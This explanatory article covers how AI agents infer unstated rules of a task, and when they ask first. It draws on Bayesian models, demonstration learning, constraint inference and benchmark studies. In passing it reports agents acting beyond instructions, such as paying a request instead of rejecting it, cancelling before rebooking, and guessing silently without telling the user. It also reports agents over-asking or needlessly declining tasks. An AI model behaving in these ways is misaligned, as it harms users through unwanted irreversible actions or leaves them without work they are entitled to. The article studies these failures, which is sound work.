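# When an AI agent should infer unstated task rules and when it should ask first

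## What are unstated task rules, and what can an assistant do about them?

People who give an AI assistant a task rarely describe all of it. They write a line or two, or do the first item themselves and tell the assistant to continue. The task's unstated rules are the requirements they leave out, such as which items the task covers, what the assistant must not touch, and where the result should go. Getting these rules wrong can do more harm when the assistant is an *agent*, an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to edit files or run commands. An agent can delete the wrong files, while a chatbot's mistake produces a bad paragraph that the user can ignore.

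*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents work. The model proposes a command or a file edit. The software around the model, called the *scaffold* (or harness), runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the turn ends. Unless someone has set the scaffold to require approval, only the agent's own judgement can stop it from changing a file based on a vague instruction.

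Suppose a folder holds 400 photos, of which 20 are from 2019, 100 are blurry, and 5 are both. The user moves one blurry 2019 photo to another folder and says "do the rest like this". The move is a *demonstration*, a record of someone doing the task, from which an agent can try to infer the rule that person followed. But the user may want to move the blurry photos, the 2019 photos, or only the blurry photos from 2019. Each of these is a *candidate rule*, meaning a rule that fits the instructions and examples given so far. Odder rules also fit, such as moving every photo of the same person. The user has one rule in mind and may not have noticed that there are others.

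An *underspecified request* is one that still fits more than one intended outcome after the agent has considered everything it can find out alone. If the destination folder is named "Blurry", the agent has little doubt about what the user wants, though the same request could be unclear with another folder name. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) separates underspecification from ambiguity. In the paper's terms, an expression is ambiguous when it has several meanings, while underspecification depends on both the request and its surroundings, so the same request can be clear in one setting and not in another. In its example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays it, although rejecting it would also fit the instruction. An agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user said to request $30 from him has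 made a different kind of mistake, because that instruction was complete.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an unclear task from a clear task with an unclear input. If the task is to work out whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task is clear, but the sentence doesn't contain the answer. In the photo example, the task itself is unclear. Had the user written "move the photos from 2019", the agent would know the rule but might still not know what to do with a photo that has no date. Asking about that photo would resolve only one case, whereas asking about an unclear rule would tell the agent how to handle the rest of the folder.

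### What can be missing, and what the gap does

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long multi-step jobs, sorts missing information into four kinds. These are based on where agents failed or diverged when details were missing from 33 simulated office tasks.

| Kind | What the agent lacks | Everyday request | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary." | For whom? How long? |
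| Constraint | Limits, filters, thresholds, methods | "Book a reasonable flight." | What is the budget? |
| Input | The file, data or system to work from | "Use the latest dataset." | Which one, and where is it? |
| Context | Background that the user takes for granted | "Send the report to the team." | Which team? By email or chat? |

In the photo folder example, the agent is missing a constraint. It knows that it should move pictures but not which ones. The boundaries between the kinds of missing information are not sharp, and other researchers draw them differently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds and counts inputs as part of context.

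They also found that the kinds of gap do different damage. Across 20,160 runs, agents with full instructions completed 77% of tasks. When the goal was vague or absent, completion fell to about 20%, partly because some agents stopped to ask and the test gave them no reply. Gaps in context cut completion almost as far and also used the most tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Gaps in the constraints barely affected completion, but compliance with the user's restrictions fell from 99% of runs to about 26%. When the restrictions were missing altogether, no run both finished the task and respected them. That result is a little unfair to the agents, since the evaluators held them to rules that the instructions had left out, but people are commonly in the same position when a client forgets to mention something.

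When a request leaves out a detail, the task may fail, the agent may produce a valid result that the user did not want, or nothing may be lost. Pu and colleagues tested for these outcomes by deleting details from clear requests and running agents on each altered request several times. They classed a gap as outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if the outcome changed from run to run, and benign if the agent reliably worked out the missing detail. Some deletions produced a new task instead. For example, a request to find all users between 18 and 34 becomes a complete request for all users if the ages are removed, and an agent will carry it out without difficulty. Of 233 altered requests built from the office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. These proportions are a poor guide to everyday use because the method favoured details that looked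 important and hard to guess. Harmless gaps are probably far more common in ordinary requests.

Pu and colleagues dropped the new tasks from their benchmark, which made sense for their purpose, but these may be the worst cases for a user because nothing about the result looks broken. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found the same problem in research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. When they removed the scope of a question or blurred its technical terms, the reports usually met the original need significantly less well. Yet in the two agents whose citations they could check, the cited documents supported the claims about as often as before, so the reader gets a well-sourced answer to a somewhat different question. Ji and colleagues note that the same gap in the instructions can be harmless on one task and catastrophic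 on another, depending on what the agent can access.

### Why no request states every rule

Users can't specify everything they want, for reasons lawyers and economists have long known. A contract that fixed the right behaviour in every possible circumstance would be a *complete contingent contract*, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why people can't normally write one. They fail to foresee some cases, and working out terms for the cases they do foresee takes more effort than it is worth. Some conditions are hard to describe unambiguously or impossible to verify afterwards. People also sometimes leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a simple contract such as "deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200" doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten.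 *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, whose possible outputs are too numerous for anyone to specify the right one in every case.

Human contracts work even when they leave rules unstated, because the written words are only part of the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a mover whose contract pays for each box carried across a room and mentions nothing else. When a vase is in the way, the mover walks around it. Law and custom supply an *implied term* about not breaking things, and both sides know this. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

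There is an argument from linguistics that short requests are efficient as well as inevitable. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, start from a listener's uncertainty about which meaning *m*, out of a set *M*, the speaker intends. Information theory measures it in bits as

H[M] = −Σ P(m) log P(m),

where P(m) is the probability of each meaning. Two equally likely meanings make one bit. If the listener also knows the context *C*, and the context carries any information about meaning, the average uncertainty is smaller: H[M|C] < H[M]. An efficient speaker supplies only the smaller amount, since the rest would repeat what the listener already has. Anyone who reads the message without the context will then find it ambiguous. "Run" is vague in a dictionary and clear at a baseball game.

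The argument depends on speaker and listener using the context in much the same way, but a person and an agent often don't. The person who moved the photo knows why the other folder exists, but the agent may see only a path name.

Language models learn many human customs from the text they are trained on. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models meet requirements that are left out of their instructions, using 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of writing task. In 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format (70.7%), where most users want the same thing, and worst on rules that apply only under some condition (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because performance dropped by up to 19% as the list grew. The models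 date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures are out of date, but it is still reasonable to expect models to guess conventions more easily than exceptions particular to one user.

People also don't always know at the start what they will want. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and compared the first and final versions of queries that the researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final version contained information missing from the first. The researchers most often left out the scope of the question, then the right technical term, then their preferences about the answer. The sample contains only reworded queries, so it can't show how often requests in general leave out information.

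### What an agent can do about a gap

The agent can infer the rule from the example, the wording and general custom, as the mover does with the vase. It can also look for the rule. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) divides an agent's tools into those that look things up, those that verify, and those that commit, meaning that they change something. The first two kinds change nothing, so looking first takes only time and computation. In the photo case, the agent could open the destination folder. Finding a dozen sharp pictures from 2019 would give it strong evidence of what the user wants. If the folder is empty, the agent may find nothing else that reveals the user's intention. Wen and colleagues think agents need to be able to distinguish what further search can settle from what only the user can supply.

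The agent can make some progress without committing itself by taking a reversible step. It might copy photos instead of moving them, or only list the files it would move. It might begin with the blurry 2019 photos, which all three of the main candidate rules cover. The order of steps also matters. One of Liu and colleagues' tasks is to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. They saw leading models cancel first and only then discover that there was no suitable seat.

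An assistant can also ask the user a *clarifying question*, which is meant to settle which candidate rule is the right one, such as "All the blurry ones, or only those from 2019?" "Shall I go ahead?" doesn't settle this, because a user who has only one rule in mind will say yes without saying which rule it is.

The agent can also act on a *stated assumption*, a guess that it reports so the user can correct it. For example, it might report, "I moved every blurry photo, whatever the year." If it moves the photos without reporting this, it has made a silent guess, and the user may not find out until months later. Reporting a guess doesn't improve the guess, though. In three of Wen and colleagues' four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed anything missing. This is probably because agents notice the larger gaps, which are also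 the hardest for them to fill by guessing. A stated assumption helps only if the user reads it and can still undo the work.

Finally, the agent can decline the task. This makes sense when no action would be right, for instance because the instructions contradict each other or a necessary tool is missing. When the instructions only leave something out, declining is a poor choice because it returns the whole task to the user without saying what the agent needs to proceed.

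### Why neither "always ask" nor "never ask" works

An agent that never asks will eventually encounter a rule that only the user knows. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes getting agents to pursue users' actual goals as "one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development", and links it to knowing when to stop and ask.

If no request states every rule, an agent that always asks will never run out of questions. It could ask whether a slightly soft portrait counts as blurry, whether the file names should stay the same, and what to do about duplicates. The user would have been happy for the agent to assume the answers to most of these. Pu and colleagues note that each question interrupts someone and delays the work until they reply, and that too many questions reduce trust. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming agents, warns that unnecessary questions can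 waste the user's effort without improving the outcome, and that the replies can fill the agent's context with irrelevant material.

An agent can err by *under-asking*, which means guessing when a question would have been worth the interruption, or by *over-asking*, which means asking when it wouldn't. Liu and colleagues built a test that penalizes both. It has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, one task is fit to carry out and the other contains a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. The agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always stops to ask. The scoring rule guarantees those zeros, so they don't measure how much trouble either habit would cause in an office. They do show that an agent can't do well on the test if it ignores the task at hand. Even an agent that chooses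 at random whether to act or stop can't be expected to score above 25%.

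## What can an example reveal about the rule behind it?

A single example rules out some candidate rules but leaves others possible. When the user moves a blurry photo from 2019, the agent can drop "move the sharp photos" and "move the photos from 2020", because that photo fits neither. "Move the blurry photos" and "move the photos from 2019" both still fit. The agent can do better than guessing at random between them, because the user would have been more likely to pick this photo under one rule than under the other.

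### Bayes' rule and the size of a rule

The standard arithmetic for this is Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each candidate rule before it sees the example. It multiplies each prior by a *likelihood*, the probability of seeing this example if that rule is the right one. Then it rescales the products so that they add up to 1, which gives the *posterior* probabilities:

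P(rule | example) = P(example | rule) × P(rule) / Σ P(example | rule′) × P(rule′)

The sum runs over all the candidate rules.

Tenenbaum (1999), in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, used Bayes' rule to explain how people learn a concept from a few cases that fit it, without ever seeing one that doesn't. Most of the work is in the likelihood. Suppose someone picks examples at random from the cases that fit the rule. If rule h covers |h| cases, each of them has a chance of 1/|h| of being the one picked, so for n independent examples

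P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

provided that they all fit h. If any of them doesn't, the likelihood is zero. This is the *size principle*. A narrow rule gives each of its few cases a higher probability than a broad rule gives each of its many, and the advantage multiplies with every further example.

Tenenbaum's illustration is a game with whole numbers up to 100. A computer program accepts some of them, and the learner sees it accept 16. Both "even numbers" and "powers of two" fit. There are 50 even numbers and six powers of two from 2 to 64, so 16 is about eight times as likely under the narrower rule. If the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, the factor grows to about 4,800. Four even numbers drawn at random could all be powers of two, but that would be very unlikely.

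Eight people played the game. After seeing only 16, they rated most other numbers about equally likely to fit the rule, though they thought 8 slightly more likely than 9, and 17 slightly more likely than 87. After seeing all four examples, they rated nearly every number close to 0 or close to 1, depending on whether it was a power of two. A Bayesian model with 5,083 candidate rules matched their ratings closely (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit dropped to 0.74 without the size principle, and it was only 0.47 for a model that always used just the narrowest rule. Eight people is a tiny sample, though Tenenbaum found the same shift in a word-learning task, where learners narrowed the meaning of a new word far more after seeing three dalmatians than after seeing one toy animal.

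The photo folder works the same way. It holds 20 photos from 2019 and 100 blurry ones. Say the agent thinks that people clear out blurry pictures more often than they pull out a single year, and so starts with 0.75 for "blurry" and 0.25 for "from 2019". (The rule that covers only photos that are both can wait.) If the user looked for a photo that fits the rule and took one at random, the products are

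"from 2019": 0.25 × 1/20 = 0.0125

"blurry": 0.75 × 1/100 = 0.0075

Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of 0.625 for "from 2019" and 0.375 for "blurry". One photo was enough to make "from 2019" the more likely rule, although "blurry" started out three times as likely. If the user picks two more photos in the same way and both are also blurry and from 2019, the probability of "from 2019" rises to about 0.98.

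The agent can judge each photo without choosing one rule for the whole folder. In Tenenbaum's model, the probability that a new case belongs is the total probability of all the rules that cover it. After one example, a sharp photo from 2019 belongs with probability 0.625 and a blurry photo from 2016 with probability 0.375. The other four blurry photos from 2019 belong under either rule, so the agent only has reason to hesitate over the 110 photos that fit only one.

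How many examples a learner needs depends on which rules are possible. A few are enough when the narrowest rule that fits covers far fewer cases than the next narrowest, as with powers of two and even numbers, but the learner needs more when many rules of similar size overlap. For rectangles on a plane, where a slightly larger rectangle is always possible, Tenenbaum gives a figure of around 50. An agent that has to guess a threshold, such as how blurry is too blurry, also needs many examples. After three, it may know that sharpness matters but have little idea where the cut-off is.

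### How the user came to pick the example

These figures all assume that the user went looking for a photo that fits. If the user had instead opened a photo at random and moved it because it fit their rule, the chance of opening that photo would have been 1/400 under either rule. The likelihoods would then cancel, leaving the agent at its prior probabilities of 0.25 for "from 2019" and 0.75 for "blurry". Its best guess would switch to "blurry", even though it saw the same move. More photos picked this way wouldn't help if they all fit both rules.

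Psychologists call the first way of picking *strong sampling* and the random one *weak sampling*. There are other ways too. For example, the user might have picked from a window showing only the 20 photos from 2019. All 20 fit the rule "from 2019", but only five fit "blurry", so "blurry" is now the narrower rule and the size principle favors it.

| How the user picked | Likelihood under "from 2019" | Likelihood under "blurry" | Posterior for "from 2019" | Posterior for "blurry" |
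|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked through the folder for one that fits | 1/20 | 1/100 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Opened one at random, and it fitted | 1/400 | 1/400 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Looked for one that fits among the 2019 photos only | 1/20 | 1/5 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Looked through the folder three times | (1/20)³ | (1/100)³ | 0.98 | 0.02 |

People are sensitive to how examples were selected. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, asked students to imagine that they were scientists on an unexplored island. Everyone saw the same 20 small birds, all with "plaxium blood". Some students read that there had been time to sample only small birds. Others read that the sample included only animals that had passed a screening test for plaxium blood. The screening group was less willing to believe that other animals had it too. This was reasonable, because if owls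 or mice had plaxium blood, some should have turned up in a sample open to any animal with it. A sample restricted to small birds could never have included an owl, so the lack of owls was not evidence that owls don't have plaxium blood. The effect appeared in all four of the paper's experiments. However, Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the principle more often when they knew that the examples came from the cases that fit, but not consistently even then.

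So an agent that wants to learn from an example has to judge how the person chose it. The photo's position in the list is often a clue, since a user who picks the first photo probably started at the top, while one who picks number 212 probably searched the folder. The user's wording can help too, as "I've done the first one" and "here's a typical one" describe different ways of choosing. If the clues don't settle the question, the agent can average over the possibilities. If it considers a search of the folder and a random pick equally likely, the probability that the rule is "from 2019" comes to about 0.58, which is a weak basis for acting.

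### Examples from someone who is trying to teach

A person who knows that the agent will learn from the example may choose one that gets the rule across. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two equations, in which d is the example and h the rule:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

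The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right rule, and α sets how strongly. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the rule. The learner applies Bayes' rule, knowing how the teacher chooses. The teacher's equation and the learner's equation each depend on the other's result, so one way to solve them is to start from random picking and compute each in turn until the results stop changing.

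To test the equations, the researchers had 73 students play a game about a hidden rectangle. Students playing the teacher saw the rectangle and marked two points to help someone else find it. They strongly favoured the corners when marking points inside the rectangle, and put nearly all outside points close to its edge. Students playing the learner expected this. If they believed a teacher had chosen the two points, they tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not.

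In the photo folder, a helpful teacher of the rule "blurry" would avoid photos from 2019, since they also fit the other rule, and a helpful teacher of "from 2019" would pick a sharp photo. The photo that the user moved is a poor teaching example for either rule. If the agent still treats the user as a teacher, one round of the equations (with α = 1) raises the probability of "from 2019" from 0.625 to about 0.75. This is because a learner who saw that photo would lean towards "from 2019", so a teacher of "blurry" has more reason to avoid it. It is more natural to conclude that the user wasn't teaching and never noticed the second rule, or that the rule is "blurry and from 2019", for which no better example exists.

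One example can reveal only a limited amount about the rule behind it, even when a teacher designs it to help. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, asked 151 people to teach three short bead patterns by making a single ten-bead necklace that contained all of them, with a bonus if learners did well. Another 295 people then tried to recover the patterns, and on average they found about one of the three. Learners did better with necklaces made by people than with necklaces drawn at random from those that contained the patterns, but ambiguity was unavoidable. In one worked case, a well-chosen necklace still fitted 13 wrong sets of patterns, and a worse one fitted 46. Even an idealized Bayesian learner with no lapses of attention or memory recovered only about 1.2 patterns, so most of the shortfall came from the examples and not from the people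 studying them.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) conclude that if an agent can't tell whether the user is teaching, it is safer to assume they aren't. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and wants to learn whether it may walk on grass. It sees a person take the pavement. Someone who is simply walking, and who may use both, takes the pavement half the time, so a robot that began with even odds should now think there is a two-thirds chance that grass is off limits. A teacher who wanted to show that grass was allowed would have walked on it, so a robot that takes the person for a teacher becomes certain that grass is forbidden. If the person was simply walking, the robot has learned a rule that may not exist.

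They then prove that this is the worse of the two mistakes in any task where person and robot share the same goal. A robot that reads behaviour literally, assuming the person is simply doing the task, does at least as well when the person is trying to teach it as when they aren't. When the person isn't teaching, the literal reading is the best one available, so a robot that assumes they are teaching can't do better. Data from 60 people who gave demonstrations in a simple grid game were consistent with this. The literal reading did slightly better even when people *were* trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. Real teachers don't teach the way the equations describe. For an agent that has seen one photo moved and has no sign that the person is teaching, 0.625 is a more defensible figure than 0.75.

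### What the demonstrator never does

A recording of someone at work shows the cases they left alone as well as the ones they acted on. If the user opens a blurry photo from 2016, closes it, and then moves the one from 2019, the rule is probably not "move blurry photos". The cases left alone matter most for inferring prohibitions, because no action can demonstrate a rule such as "don't delete the backups".

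Inverse reinforcement learning usually tries to infer people's goals from their behavior. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume that the goal and the effort each step takes are already known, and infer prohibitions from what a person conspicuously doesn't do. They look for rules that would explain why the person didn't take an easier way to the goal.

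Suppose the task is to free up space on a full laptop. The user could delete old files, which takes 1 unit of effort, or copy them to an external drive first, which takes 3. The method assumes that people usually, but not always, choose easier paths, with the probability of a path proportional to e^(−effort). If both paths are allowed, the user takes the harder one with probability e⁻³/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about 0.12. If a rule forbids deleting anything without a copy, only the harder path is left, so its probability is 1. Seeing the user take it once is therefore about eight times as likely if the rule exists, and seeing it three times is about 590 times as likely. This follows the same logic as the size principle, because a prohibition leaves fewer paths and so makes each remaining one more probable.

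In general, with reward R(ξ) for a path ξ (here, minus the cost) and a set of prohibitions C, the probability of a path that C allows is

P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C)

where Z(C) adds up e^R over all the paths that C allows. The demonstrations fix the top of the fraction, so the best explanation is the one that makes Z(C) as small as possible without forbidding anything that the person did. The algorithm begins with no prohibitions. For each place, action or feature that could be off limits, it calculates what share of the expected paths would include it. It then forbids the one with the largest share that appears in no demonstration, recalculates, and repeats. It stops when another prohibition would barely improve the match between expected and observed behaviour.

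The researchers tried this on a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, and the prohibitions the algorithm found were real. They also used other researchers' recordings of people walking across a room. Walks across the empty floor showed how people move when nothing is in the way, and the algorithm then had to explain the paths that 16 volunteers took with an obstacle on the floor. From the paths alone, it inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it also marked three empty squares as forbidden.

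The results were sensitive to when the algorithm stopped adding prohibitions. When it could add them for very small gains in fit and had fewer than ten demonstrations, it matched the observed paths closely by inferring many rules that didn't exist. If nothing limits what the algorithm may forbid, the best-fitting answer is always to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. In the photo folder, that would be a rule against touching the other 399 photos. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple prohibition at a time, and they also mention drawing up a list of plausible prohibitions in advance. An agent working from one or two demonstrations needs such limits even more than their algorithm did.

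The grid also prohibited diagonal moves up and to the left, but the algorithm missed this rule because the goal was at the bottom right, so travellers had no reason to make those moves anyway. An agent can learn from the absence of something only if it had reason to expect that thing. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) derives this point from Bayes' rule for learning in general. A user who has never emailed a customer's data to an outside address may be following a strict policy, or may never have had a reason to send any.

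Even when someone avoids a tempting, easier path, a prohibition isn't the only possible reason. They may have been unable to take it, a problem that *I Know What You Meant* (2020) addresses for robots that learn from people with limited control over the robot's movements. Someone who moves files one at a time, for example, may not know how to select several. The path may also be allowed but risky. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to uncertain outcomes and estimates the person's tolerance for risk together with the prohibitions.

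People also make careless mistakes. Scobee and Sastry's method discards any prohibition that a single demonstration breaks, so one hasty deletion would make it discard the rule about copies. Similarly, the user who closed the blurry photo from 2016 may have meant to move it. If the agent starts with a probability of 0.75 for "blurry" and thinks the user overlooks one fitting photo in ten, that skipped photo lowers the probability to about 0.23. If the user overlooks half of them, "blurry" remains more likely than not, at 0.6. The weight of a skipped photo therefore depends on how careful the user is, which the agent has to estimate from the same recording. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) presents methods for inferring a person's expertise and preferences together.

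### What the surroundings reveal

Even when nobody has demonstrated anything, the state in which an agent finds its environment can show what people want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a room that people can cross on a paved path or on a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have evidently been walking around it, and a robot should too.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. A robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been living for some time. For each set of preferences θ that Alice might have, the algorithm considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the present state s₀, and adds up their probabilities:

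P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ), over all pasts that end in s₀

It then looks for the θ that makes the present state most probable. Suppose Alice asks the robot to go to the purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is more likely to be intact if Alice minds breaking vases than if she doesn't, so the robot walks around it.

The same reasoning can show that a change is welcome. In another of the simulated rooms, a toy train runs on batteries, and nobody restocks the spares. One of the two original spares is gone, and the train is still running. The algorithm infers that Alice wants the train to run and doesn't mind using up batteries, so the robot delivers the last one, although its instructions mention only the door. Two simpler methods, which penalize the robot for changing things, treat using a battery as damage and let the train stop.

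In a third room, the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. Its survival was not evidence of her wishes, so the algorithm gave it almost no weight and the robot walked straight over the vase. The robot avoided the vase when it had no information about where Alice had started, because it then also considered pasts in which she would have passed the vase. An agent working on someone's computer will often find things whose survival is similarly hard to interpret. An old archive may be intact because the owner values it or because nobody has opened it in years.

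The longer the vase has survived in a busy room, the stronger the evidence that someone cares about it. But an algorithm that overestimates how long Alice has been active will misjudge her projects. If it assumes she took a hundred steps to pick only two apples, it will infer that she doesn't want apples very much. This is one reason to trust the surroundings more as evidence of what to leave alone than of what to do. Another, from Shah and colleagues, is that a robot that infers tasks from the room may do one of those instead of the task Alice set.

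All of these rooms are tiny, and the researchers told the algorithm how the room worked and which features could matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of that help by training networks to simulate human actions backwards in time. Its algorithm could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of a simulated body performing it. A shared drive is still a very different setting, but an agent with file access can apply the idea informally. If the folder next to the destination is called "2018" and holds both sharp and blurry photos, the user probably sorts by year.

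Preferences inferred from the surroundings usually favour leaving things as they are, while a request usually asks for a change, so the two will often conflict. Shah and colleagues combined the two in a weighted sum, but they suggest it might be better for the robot to tell the user about the conflict and ask what to do.

### When the true rule is not on the list

Bayes' rule ranks only the candidates that the agent has thought of, so the agent can become confident in a wrong rule when the right one is missing. In the photo folder, the calculation so far has left out "blurry and from 2019", which covers only five photos. If that rule gets a prior of 0.05 and the other two shrink in proportion, one deliberately chosen example puts "from 2019" at 0.41, the combined rule at 0.34 and "blurry" at 0.25. After three examples that are all blurry and from 2019, the combined rule is at 0.93 and "from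 2019" has fallen to 0.07. An agent that never considered the combined rule would by then be 98% sure of "from 2019", and would move 15 sharp photos that the user wanted to keep in place.

If the examples are more alike than chance would explain, in a way that the agent's preferred rule doesn't cover, the agent has probably missed something. Only a quarter of the photos from 2019 are blurry, so if the year were all that mattered, three examples would all be blurry only about once in 64 tries. An agent can run this check even when it has no better rule to offer.

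The opposite danger is that the agent considers too many possible rules. One photo has a date, a size, a place, a file name and several people in it, and any of these could be mistaken for the rule. The size principle makes this worse because it favors narrow rules, and an accidental feature that few photos share looks like one. A well-known version of this problem in machine learning is *shortcut learning*. Tamkin and colleagues describe a model that is supposed to learn to recognize objects but learns to recognize a watermark instead, because the watermark was enough to get every training example right.

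An agent's prior beliefs about which rules are likely let it discount accidental features of an example. People rarely sort photos by file size, so an agent that knows this can give that rule very little weight. In Bayesian models of rule learning, researchers specify the building blocks of the candidate rules, such as "and", "or" and "not". Language models have no such list, but Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) found in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* that language models fit human learning of such rules at least as well as the best Bayesian models.

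Examples that differ from the first one also help. If the user moved only photos that are blurry and from 2019, no number of them would rule out the combined rule. Moving one sharp photo from 2019 would rule out both "blurry" and the combined rule, along with most of the first photo's accidental features. Users who don't realize that their example is ambiguous have no reason to supply that second photo, but the agent can work out which photo would resolve the ambiguity and ask about it.

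## How well do language models recover rules from examples?

Before an agent can ask about the right photo, it has to notice that the example fits more than one rule. Most experiments with language models test either *matching the examples*, which means handling the next case correctly, or *stating the rule*, which means putting it into words. *Knowing that several rules fit* is a separate ability. An agent that has seen one blurry photo from 2019 could move the next blurry 2019 photo correctly, and even write "the rule is photos from 2019", without ever considering that the rule might be "blurry photos".

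### Matching the examples

In 2022, Tamkin and colleagues built AmbiBench, a test in which a model has to label each sentence X or Y and there are two possible rules for doing so. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, but only one of these features decides the label. The test has six such tasks, in three pairs. The other two pairs combine religious leaders with the gender of a pronoun, and proper nouns with negation.

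The first experiment gave two labelled sentences that differed in two features, such as one about a hawk in a canyon (X) and one about a director in a museum (Y), and asked for the label of a third, about a hiker in a meadow. The hiker is a person, like the director, but is outdoors, like the hawk, so the examples don't determine the label. The instruction either named the feature that mattered or had the words "category withheld" instead. When it named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's two best models, both trained on human feedback, came close. A large model without that training and small models with it did poorly.

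When the category was withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%, the best score possible by guessing. But people scored 100% on negation, even without knowing what to look for. They probably assumed that a "not" was the important part of the sentence, which would lead them to the wrong label whenever the rule was about names.

A second experiment gave up to 20 examples, varied the two features independently, and showed the correct answer after each guess. Each sentence after the first has an even chance of separating the two rules, so both rules still fit after five examples only about 6% of the time. An ideal Bayesian learner would therefore nearly always know the rule early on. The best model learned significantly better than the 96 human participants but fell well short of that ideal. The researchers warn against calling this result superhuman, since people may get tired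 or distracted over 20 near-identical sentences.

One finding about training is still useful, though these models are now of historical interest. Tamkin and colleagues took a plain language model that had done badly and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 272 sets of ambiguous examples from four of the tasks. On the other two tasks, it then caught up with the best model and seemed to overtake it over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar sentences in which only one feature varied didn't help, so the model needed practice at telling two rules apart rather than more practice at labelling.

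### Stating the rule

Tamkin and colleagues also asked their best models to name the withheld category after 20 examples. The models sometimes named it correctly for religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other categories, even though they had labelled the sentences well.

Loo and colleagues studied this gap with more complicated rules. Models had to learn what makes an object "wudsy", an invented word, from 25 sets of one to five objects that differed in size, colour and shape. After each set, the model saw the correct labels. Of the 112 rules, 34 depended only on the object itself, as in "blue or small", while the other 78 also depended on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". The researchers compared the models with people who had done the same task in an earlier experiment.

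In the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% correctly on the simpler rules, compared with 93.2% for the average person. On the rules about the whole set, the small open model Gemma 7B did best of the models, with 78.4% correct, compared with 79.2% for people.

The researchers then had GPT-4 write down its rule before labelling each set, and counted the rule as correct if it fit every label so far. GPT-4's final rule was correct for only 15 of the 34 simpler rules (44%) and none of the 78 others, compared with 82% and 23% for a standard Bayesian model. So for more than half of the simpler rules, GPT-4's final rule contradicted an example it had already seen. When the true rule was "blue circles", for instance, it wrote "large and blue", which got 15% of the known labels wrong. An agent could reject such a rule by checking it against the examples before acting on it.

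People may not be much better at this. In the earlier experiment, their descriptions were generally much vaguer than the rules they seemed to be using. Those descriptions were not analysed, so there is no human figure to compare with the 15 out of 34.

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) ruled out one possible explanation for models failing to recover a rule: that the examples contained too little information. Each case in the test has seven or eight attributes, each of them low, medium or high, and at most four of these matter. Depending on the type of rule, a case qualifies if it meets all the conditions, any of them, or at least a set number. The researchers told the models the type of rule, gave them 100 or 200 labelled cases, and checked that exactly one rule fit those cases.

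Four open models labelled new cases correctly 67% to 83% of the time. The rules they stated gave the correct label for new cases only 50% to 63% of the time, and a coin flip would get 50%. No model ever identified exactly which attributes mattered. On average they listed between 6.6 and 7.5 attributes, nearly all of them. GPT-4 had done something similar with the wudsy objects, combining features of whichever objects had qualified. An agent that did this with the photo folder might conclude that the user wants blurry photos from 2019 that are in landscape format, larger than 3 MB and taken on a weekend.

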